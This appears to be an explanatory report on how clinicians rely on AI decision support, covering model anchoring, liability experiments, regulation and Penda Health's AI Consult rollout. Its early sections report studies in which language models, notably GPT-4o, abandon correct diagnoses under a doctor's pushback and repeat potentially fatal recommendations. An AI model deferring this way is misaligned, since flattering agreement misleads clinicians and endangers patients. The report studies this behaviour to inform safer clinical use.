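With conversational AI, the doctor's judgment can also anchor the model's. If a doctor describes a case and adds that it looks like pneumonia, the model may answer "pneumonia" partly because the doctor suggested it. The doctor may then treat the answer as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats their own.

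Everett and colleagues found signs of this in their trial, although they had instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, they compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the three a physician had proposed. The AI's list included all three in 3% of cases when the system had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had. Yet 97% of the clinician-first group said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list.

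Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the effect in simulations based on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 variants of eight language models, using different reasoning settings, and ran each case 20 times. Each variant received the case first alone, then with an expert's diagnoses and recommended next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

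| | Case alone | With the expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that shared at least three diagnoses with the expert | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Runs that shared at least three next steps with the expert | 20.3% | 53.8% |

The models' lists also included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. But the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it.

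The researchers then replaced the expert's reasoning with misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The correct diagnosis then appeared significantly less often for 14 of the 21 variants. The average fall across all 21 was 5.4 points, with a fall of 29.8 for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading reasoning also recommended harmful next steps. Clinicians had rated some of these steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those at least once in its 20 runs.

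A model that never changed its answer would not be safer, because the doctor is sometimes right. Lopez and colleagues also simulated doctors who argued with the models. GPT-4o always switched when it was wrong and the doctor argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also switched in 97% of runs when it was right and the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. The GPT-5 variants with reasoning switched in 6% to 7% of runs when the doctor was wrong, but in only about 27% when the doctor was right, so they usually kept their wrong diagnosis.

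Agreement from an AI system that has seen the doctor's opinion is therefore weak confirmation. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis is right in 60 of 100 cases. An independent AI system agrees with 80% of the correct diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, while a system that has seen the doctor's opinion agrees with 95% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The doctor is right in 48 of the 52 cases (92%) where the independent system agrees, but in only 57 of the 85 (67%) where the other system does.

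| | Agrees with a correct diagnosis | Agrees with a wrong diagnosis | Chance the doctor is right when the AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 48 | 4 | 92% |
| AI that has seen the doctor's opinion | 57 | 28 | 67% |

Agreement with the independent system raises the chance that the doctor is right from 60% to 92%. Agreement with the other system raises it only to 67%, although the doctor sees the same reassuring message.

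### Keeping the two opinions independent

The simplest remedy is to run the AI on the case before telling it what the doctor thinks. The system can then hide the result until the doctor has recorded a judgement, so that neither opinion influences the other. This only works if the case description doesn't reveal what the doctor suspects. Patient records often do, and the AI assistant in the Kenyan trial based its advice on what the clinical officer had already typed.

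If a clinician has to share an opinion with the AI, expressing doubt helps. Lopez and colleagues tested three models with an added statement that the clinician was not confident in their own reasoning. The models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading reasoning and still benefited from expert reasoning. However, the statement did not reliably stop them from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

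Running the model several times can remove more of the potentially fatal steps. When the researchers kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, but the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

When the clinician and the AI judge independently and disagree, someone still has to settle the disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe three approaches from the academic debate: defer to the AI, let the clinician overrule it, or ask another person for an opinion. A fixed rule to defer or overrule doesn't account for how likely each side is to be right or how much harm each mistake would do. Asking a colleague takes longer but can add new evidence, especially if the colleague assesses the patient before hearing either answer.

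### Showing AI only in selected cases

A hospital can also avoid much of the problem by showing fewer outputs, for example by giving the AI's opinion only when clinicians ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested this design partly because people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. The results for this design did not differ significantly from those for the other two forcing steps.

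The drawback is that people ask for help only when they think they need it. Suppose a doctor makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases but feels unsure in only eight of those 20. If the doctor consults the AI only when unsure, the AI can't correct the other 12 mistakes, however accurate it is.

Another option is to record the doctor's answer first and show the AI's only if the two answers differ. In the earlier example of a doctor who is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI system that is right in 90, with independent errors, the doctor would see 26 outputs instead of 100. But the AI's answer would also stay hidden when both are wrong, which happens more often when their errors overlap. Because the doctor judges first, this design could still lead to under-reliance.

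A system could instead hide outputs when its confidence is low. That would remove many wrong outputs if its confidence tracks its accuracy, but it could also hide correct ones in difficult cases, where clinicians most need help. Whatever rule the system uses to hide outputs, clinicians need to know whether a blank screen means that the AI's output matches their judgment, that its confidence is low, or that it has not assessed the patient.

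### When a forced first judgement costs too much

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first group took 57 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the instructions, all in the clinician-first group, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to the day of a doctor who sees 20 patients. The added time could be smaller in practice, because doctors often have to write down a diagnosis anyway.

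The extra clicks can also defeat the purpose of having doctors enter a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A doctor may type whatever comes to mind, or "unclear", just to reach the next screen, and the record would then show a first judgement that the doctor never really made.

The greater doubt about correct outputs matters more as AI systems improve. In the nutrition experiment, forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and apparently lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing steps improve average accuracy only if more than about 21% of suggestions are wrong. If 10% were wrong, they would lower it by nearly three points. The break-even point could be very different for clinicians, because the experiment tested lay people choosing ingredients. Forcing steps can also be worthwhile at a lower error rate if the mistakes they prevent are much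 more harmful than the ones they cause.

Requiring clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's is impractical in resuscitation, when a patient's heart has stopped or their airway is blocked. Even a short delay can do more harm than the step could prevent, and the team leader can't stop to type. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under heavy mental load were more likely to reject algorithmic advice, to preserve their autonomy. Making them commit to an answer first could strengthen that tendency. It would be better for the team to decide in advance which outputs justify immediate action and which they can ignore until the patient is stable.

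In high-volume screening, clinicians make many quick judgements, and most patients are healthy. If recording a first opinion takes 15 seconds, it adds about 42 hours for every 10,000 mammograms. A clinic could instead require a first opinion on a small random sample. This wouldn't directly protect the other patients, but it would let the clinic measure RAIR and RSR and see whether its radiologists are accepting too many wrong outputs or rejecting too many correct ones.

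## How liability and regulation affect the decision

A clinician deciding whether to follow an AI output may also consider who will be blamed if the patient is harmed. Fear of blame can lead a clinician to accept a wrong output or reject a correct one, depending on which choice seems easier to defend in court.

### How blame changes the action threshold

The action threshold compares the harm of treating a healthy patient (H) with the benefit of treating a sick one (B). A clinician who fears a lawsuit adds two personal costs. Let T be the blame the clinician expects for treating a patient who turns out not to have the disease, and M the blame for leaving a sick patient untreated. If all four are on the same scale, the clinician's own threshold becomes:

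**Treat if p > (H + T) ÷ (H + T + B + M)**

Suppose an AI system marks a faint spot on a scan. A follow-up scan does one unit of harm to a healthy patient and 19 units of good to a sick one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 5%. If the radiologist's fear of missing a disease that the AI has marked adds 30 units to M, the threshold falls to 2%. A radiologist who puts the chance at 3% will then practice defensive acceptance by ordering a scan that does more harm than good on average.

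Now suppose the AI recommends an unusual treatment with one unit of harm and four of benefit, which gives a threshold of 20%. If the doctor's fear of being blamed if it causes harm adds three units to T, the threshold rises to 50%. A doctor who accepts the AI's estimate of a 35% chance of disease will still withhold the treatment, which is defensive rejection.

Malpractice law usually defines negligence as departing from customary care. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent, so a clinician could be liable for following a wrong output or for disregarding a correct one. The table shows the blame a clinician might expect under this traditional view.

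| AI recommends | Output | Clinician | Blame the clinician might expect if the patient does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | Little |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects | Heavy: departed from standard care and ignored correct advice |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Little: most doctors would have done the same |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects | Heavy: unusual care is hard to justify afterwards |
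| Unusual care | Right | Follows | Some: departed from standard care |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects | Some: gave standard care but ignored correct advice |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows | Heavy: gave unusual care on a computer's advice |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Rejects | Little |

A clinician who follows a wrong output faces little legal risk if it recommends standard care, although following it can seriously harm the patient. A legal analysis quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concludes that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm decisions the physician would have made anyway. But a physician who used AI only for confirmation would never use it to correct a mistake, so their RAIR would be zero.

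Liability could change as AI becomes more common. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent if they don't use a tool that is accurate and widely used.

### Mock jurors and an unusual dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people assign blame this way. In March 2020, a representative sample of US adults judged a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or an unusual dose five times as large, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the physician's choice harmed the patient. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

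*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US juries have to choose between experts hired by each side.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
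|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted AI advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

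None of the four groups clearly supported the traditional view that a physician who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care is safer than one who follows the advice. In 2020, US adults rated following the advice slightly more reasonable than rejecting it, and in the later samples the ratings for the two choices were statistically equivalent.

The lowest ratings went to physicians who rejected advice to give the standard dose. But these physicians also chose a very unusual dose, so their low ratings don't show the effect of rejecting AI alone. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose is fairer. In 2020, physicians were rated about 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. In the 2023 US sample, the difference was only about 0.4 points. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the researchers also recruited the two samples through different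 companies, and both studies excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. Their results support this for unusual advice, where following the AI seemed no riskier than rejecting it. When the advice is standard, doctors are under pressure to accept it. This helps patients when the advice is right, but it discourages doctors from departing from it for a patient who needs something else.

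### Radiologists who overrule a correct AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common problem, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, the results included:

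| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but it looked much worse when the AI had been correct. This gives radiologists a reason to act on AI marks they consider false. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

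Knowing an AI's error rates can make people more lenient toward a radiologist. But the fall from 50% to about 33% was for a radiologist who agreed with the AI, so it doesn't show how much error rates would help one who overruled it. That radiologist's lawyer would want jurors to know how many of the AI's marks are false alarms. If 19 in 20 are false, dismissing one may have been reasonable even though the outcome was bad.

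The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the researchers' second experiment, which tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. In it, 282 participants read about a patient with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the patient's CT scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

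When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the output, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The experiment can't show whether participants valued the second reading or the independent opinion the radiologist had formed first.

The workflow that looks better to jurors may not be better for patients. A second look could catch more bleeds, but clinicians who judge first often keep their own answer even when the AI is right. A radiologist who has already recorded "no bleed" might find it harder to accept a correct mark from the AI. A hospital that chose this workflow for legal protection would need to check that it didn't lead to more missed bleeds.

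### How well mock verdicts predict real ones

Mock verdicts are better evidence of what influences blame than of how often patients would win. Participants decided alone after reading a short description, while real jurors hear evidence for days and deliberate together. Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would also hear from competing experts, one of whom might explain why a careful doctor would reject the AI's advice. Stremitzer calls the chemotherapy experiment "just one piece of the complex picture of tort liability" in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

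Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Mock verdicts can still be informative about these claims, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But settlements also depend on legal costs and how much risk each side will accept.

The experiments also consider only cases in which the patient has already been harmed, but a doctor's overall legal risk depends on both how often patients are harmed and how often a court then blames the doctor. Suppose following a doubtful output would harm 4 in 100 patients and rejecting it would harm 2. If jurors would blame the doctor for 50% of the harms from following it and 75% of the harms from rejecting it, the doctor would lose 2 cases per 100 patients by following it and 1.5 by rejecting it. Rejecting the output would then be safer for both patient and doctor, even though jurors judge it more harshly.

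*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it.

### What physicians and patients expect

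Clinicians respond to the legal risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed 10 physicians about a hypothetical AI system that recommends drug doses. All 10 worried that physicians would rely on it without thinking, which could amount to negligence. One described a physician accepting a computer's suggestion that chest pain was acid reflux and missing a heart attack.

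The physicians already had ways to protect themselves, such as following guidelines and documenting a specialist's opinion, but some didn't know how AI would affect those protections. One worried that a lawyer could use a recorded rejection of an AI output as evidence in a lawsuit and ask how well the physician knew the guidelines. If a written explanation protects a physician only when the decision turns out well, the physician has a reason to write as little as possible. That would make it harder for a hospital to learn why clinicians reject outputs.

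According to Mansi and Riedl, most of the physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, because following it might increase their liability. This defensive rejection is the opposite of what the mock-juror results would encourage. But the quoted answers are stronger evidence that the physicians trusted their own judgement than that they feared being sued. The interviews had only 10 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, so they can't establish how common this is.

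Patients may add to the pressure to agree with AI. The MPS Foundation, set up by the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, is funding a project on how clinicians interact with AI. A panel of patients reviewed six consultations in which a clinician used an AI system. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, the patients felt anxious and less confident in the clinician. In a case with no clear national guidance, the panel thought the clinician would be blamed for a bad outcome whether they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestion, but particularly if they rejected it.

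The project team warns that clinicians may knowingly choose a worse option to avoid disagreeing with AI. In its example, option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B 20%, but the clinician chooses B because the AI recommends it. The clinician has considered the output and thinks it is wrong, so this is not automation bias.

The example works only if the 80% already takes the AI's advice into account. It could instead be the clinician's estimate before seeing the AI's output. In that case, if the AI is right in 90% of such cases and its errors are independent of the clinician's, the chance that A is right falls to 31% and B becomes the better choice. If the AI is right in only 70% of cases, A still has a 63% chance of being right. An outsider who sees only that the clinician switched to B can't tell whether the clinician was acting defensively or had learned something from the AI.

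### Should clinicians carry the liability?

Some researchers worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks", taking the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The developer chooses the training data and the hospital chooses the system, but the clinician may see only a score and have a minute to respond. If the score is wrong, the clinician is the easiest person to blame because they made the final decision. Researchers quoted in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors* call this a "no-win" situation and compare it to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) similarly argue in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that holding only physicians liable is increasingly inappropriate.

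The main argument for holding clinicians responsible is that only they see the whole patient. The physicians whom Mansi and Riedl interviewed pointed out that data can miss what a clinician learns by examining patients, talking to them or knowing their social circumstances. A developer can't notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Clinicians would also have less reason to look for such signs if they bore no responsibility for following AI outputs.

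It is fair to hold clinicians responsible for errors they had a reasonable chance to notice, but not for every error. A doctor who prescribes penicillin on an AI system's advice just after the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy has made an avoidable mistake. But if a software update makes a sepsis score read ten points too low, a doctor looking at one patient has almost no way to find out. The developer or the hospital could detect the problem by comparing scores with outcomes across many patients, so it makes more sense to hold them responsible.

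### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats much of the AI in medical devices as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Hospitals and other organisations that use these systems must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not require the overseer to be a physician, although Giorgetti and colleagues describe this as a requirement for physician oversight.

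The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. When they take effect, a nurse or doctor assigned to oversee a system will need to understand its limits and be free to overrule it. The Act does not require them to repeat the AI's work for every patient.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support software. The agency explains the exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (last revised 29 January 2026). One of the four criteria for exemption is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

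The FDA discusses automation bias under this criterion. According to the research training provider CITI Program, the agency says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the criterion because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. But the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined "time-critical".

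Another law firm, Cooley, criticises the evidence behind the FDA's concern in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), pointing out that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. Newer trials provide better evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians, but there is still little direct evidence that time pressure makes this worse. Even so, the FDA's position is reasonable, because a clinician with no time to check an output can't be expected to catch its errors.

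The FDA's guidance is for software developers and places no duty on clinicians. But exempt software reaches clinicians without FDA review, on the assumption that they can check its recommendations. Software can meet that criterion by showing its sources, even if a busy clinician never opens them.

Some US states directly regulate how clinicians use AI. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it, to standards set by the state medical board, and tell patients that they use it. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, also from 2025, bars therapists from using AI to generate treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Neither law's review requirement guarantees that the clinician will compare the AI's text with the patient.

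### Does a duty to review lead to a real check?

Lyell and colleagues told the students in their prescribing experiment to always double-check the alerts, but the students still followed most of the false ones. Being told to check did not give them the time, motivation or knowledge to do it well.

A legal duty carries serious consequences, but making clinicians responsible may not improve their decisions. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed the results of 96. The physicians diagnosed 10 written cases, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning for each and could change their own diagnosis if it differed. Three of the groups read different statements about who was responsible for the result.

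| Group | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Physicians told they were fully responsible did no better than those who read no statement, but with 24 physicians per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. The statement also carried no real threat of a lawsuit. Physicians told that responsibility was shared scored lower, possibly because they made less effort, but the difference was not statistically significant.

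The reminders improved accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), but not necessarily by helping physicians catch AI errors. Physicians who saw them agreed with ChatGPT more and changed their answers more often than those in the first two groups. If ChatGPT was usually right, the reminders may mainly have reduced under-reliance on it. They also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to trigger them.

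A duty to review is easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose a doctor has an hour to approve 60 AI-drafted messages, and a proper check takes four minutes per message. The doctor can check 15 properly and approve the other 45 unread, or skim all 60. Either way, the record will list all 60 as approved by that doctor, including any that harm a patient.

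## What hospitals and clinics can do

Hospitals and clinics decide which AI tools clinicians use, how often alerts interrupt them and how long they have to check the outputs. These choices can prevent mistakes that a clinician looking at one patient has little chance of catching. For example, a doctor with an hour to approve 60 messages can't check them all properly, but the hospital or clinic could schedule more time.

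| Step | What the organisation does | Risky decision it can prevent | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Asks what the tool is for and how the vendor tested it | Using a tool for a job nobody tested it on | Clinical lead and purchasing team |
| Local validation | Compares outputs with known results in its own patients | Trusting accuracy figures from other hospitals | Clinical safety lead and data staff |
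| Shadow mode | Logs outputs on live cases without showing them | Acting on outputs that are based on missing or wrong data | Clinical safety lead and IT team |
| Alert thresholds | Decides how serious a problem must be to interrupt a clinician | Dismissing a correct alert among many unhelpful ones | The department that receives the alerts |
| Rollout | Starts with some clinicians and fixes what gets in their way | Ignoring advice that arrives too late to use | Department head and IT team |
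| Monitoring | Reviews outputs that clinicians accepted and rejected | Following a tool that has become less accurate | Clinical safety lead |
| Withdrawal | Turns the tool off under rules agreed in advance | Relying on a tool that people already suspect is unsafe | A named executive |

Organisations divide these jobs differently, and the last column shows one reasonable arrangement. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, validate the models and pay when something goes wrong.

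### Choosing a tool and testing it locally

The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. The guidance advises US hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. This validation matters because a tool developed mainly on younger, healthier people, for example, may do worse in older patients.

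In England, an NHS organisation can ask an AI tool's manufacturer for its clinical safety case report, according to NHS England's AI and Digital Regulations Service. The report lists the risks the manufacturer identified, how it controls them, and any controls it has passed on to the hospital, which could include having a pharmacist check every dose for a child. If nobody at the hospital reads the report, these checks may not be done.

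To validate a tool locally, a hospital runs it on past cases with known results. Suppose a vendor reports that its software finds 90% of blood clots in the lung. The hospital tries the software on 50 scans with a confirmed clot, and the software finds 40, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval is 67% to 89%, so the software probably performs worse at this hospital than the vendor reported. If only 2% of the hospital's scans show a clot, staff would need to review about 2,500 scans to find those 50.

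Penda Health, the network of clinics that later hosted the Kenyan trial, audited the advice from its AI assistant, AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024 and which required clinicians to click a button to get advice. Penda's quality team scored the advice in 100 randomly chosen cases from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to assess.

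The audit found no unsafe outputs among 99, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At 1,000 outputs a day, that would be 30 unsafe ones. The audit also found that clinicians often didn't follow advice that was correct and practical. They used the assistant in only about 60% of visits.

### Shadow mode

Shadow mode means running an AI system on live cases and logging its outputs without showing them to clinicians. The hospital can see how often alerts would appear and whether the system receives the right data. It can also measure accuracy more fairly than when clinicians see the alerts, because a hidden alert can't prompt the orders that later make it look correct, as the Epic sepsis alert can.

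Shadow mode can't show how clinicians will respond to the outputs, because clinicians don't see them. Penda partly solved this by giving AI Consult to half of its clinicians and running it in shadow mode for the rest. Penda could then compare how often each group's decisions still triggered a warning at the end of a visit.

Hiding outputs also raises an ethical problem when one of them is right. During Penda's rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who had no access to AI Consult. Its hidden outputs included several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, which might have prevented the death. But about 40% of visits in the group without access ended with a red alert, so nobody could have picked out this patient by colour alone. Before hiding outputs, a hospital should decide who will look at the most serious alerts,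 how quickly, and when to contact the treating clinician.

The hospital should also make sure the outputs really are hidden. In the later Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that a configuration error had temporarily given some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult.

### Timing, speed and thresholds

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with the automatic checks and coloured signals that the later trial also used. Clinicians could choose whether to read a yellow alert, but they had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

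Penda's staff found several reasons why clinicians might ignore good advice, some in testing and others only after the launch.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, after the clinician had explained the plan | AI Consult checked each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on from it |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Engineers removed that trigger |
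| Red alerts kept appearing for minor gaps in the patient's history | Penda made the threshold more lenient, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs |
| Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming | Penda added a green tick for cases without concerns |
| Advice became slow when many clinicians used the system at once | Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds |
| Advice called for tests that the clinics didn't offer | Penda rewrote the instructions to the model |

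Testing before the launch had not revealed the slow responses. Penda's staff discovered them by watching clinicians at work in every clinic. Speed mattered so much that Penda preferred a fast model to slower ones that might reason better about difficult cases.

The threshold for red alerts affects both how many mistakes the system flags and how seriously clinicians take it. Take an invented set of 1,000 visits, 50 of which contain a serious mistake:

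| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Red alerts | 70 | 400 |
| Serious mistakes flagged | 35 | 46 |
| Share of those alerts that clinicians act on | 80% | 50% |
| Serious mistakes corrected | 28 | 23 |

The low threshold flags more mistakes, but clinicians correct fewer because they have stopped reading many of the alerts. A vendor can measure the number of mistakes flagged without visiting the hospital, but the number corrected depends on the clinicians who receive the alerts, so they should help set the threshold.

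### Getting clinicians to act on good alerts

Penda rolled out the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025, randomly assigning half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 who did not over 39,849 visits, although their totals for the two groups add up to 39,579.

To track how clinicians responded to AI Consult's alerts, Penda measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician fixed the problem behind a red alert, the tool checked again and the alert usually turned yellow or green. The rate doesn't show why a clinician left an alert unresolved.

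At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect their medicines, when it was too late to change the prescription.

From March, Penda ran a programme to encourage clinicians to use the alerts:

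- Respected colleagues in each clinic, called peer champions, explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others every week.
- Clinical leaders presented real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit.
- Each clinician received their own "left in red" rate and saw which tenth of their colleagues they belonged to.
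- Penda publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. Feedback did not help everyone equally. The rate fell from 20% to zero among the clinicians with the lowest rates, but rose again towards the end among those with the highest.

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The table shows how much less common each type of error was with AI Consult than without it.

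| Type of error | First month | After the programme began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

After the programme began, diagnostic errors occurred in an estimated 29% of visits with AI and 35% without it. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% and 57%, respectively.

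The random assignment makes it likely that AI Consult caused these differences, but it doesn't show how much the programme contributed. The engineers made the system faster in the first month, and clinicians also had time to get used to it. To isolate the programme's effect, Penda would have needed a group that had the improved software without the coaching and feedback.

The physicians also judged written records, which may have improved more than the care itself. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. The tool also did not clearly reduce treatment failures in the later randomised trial, which added no incentives to use it.

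OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the records. It also makes GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, and several authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters did not know which clinicians had AI, which gives some protection against bias, but a study by an independent team would have been more convincing.

### Does a lower "left in red" rate mean safer care?

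Clinicians can improve their "left in red" rate by satisfying the AI system, whether or not its alert is right. For example, two clinicians might each receive 100 red alerts, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts followed | 90 | 85 |
| Wrong alerts followed | 10 | 1 |
| Left in red | 0% | 14% |
| Mistakes | 10 | 6 |

Clinician A would rank first on this measure despite making more mistakes. If Penda praised A and coached B to be more like A, over-reliance would increase. B's five mistakes from ignoring correct alerts do need attention, but the measure doesn't distinguish them from the nine times B was right to ignore an alert.

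A clinician can also turn an alert green by changing the notes instead of the care. AI Consult receives only what the clinician types, so adding "breathing normal" could clear a warning even if nobody had listened to the patient's chest. Korom and colleagues don't report that anyone did this. But GPT-4.1's ratings of the records showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians' ratings showed a 12.7% reduction. They suggest that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

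The physicians' ratings also show how well the final colour matched the quality of care. The table gives the share of visits with each type of error.

| Final colour for that part of the record | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

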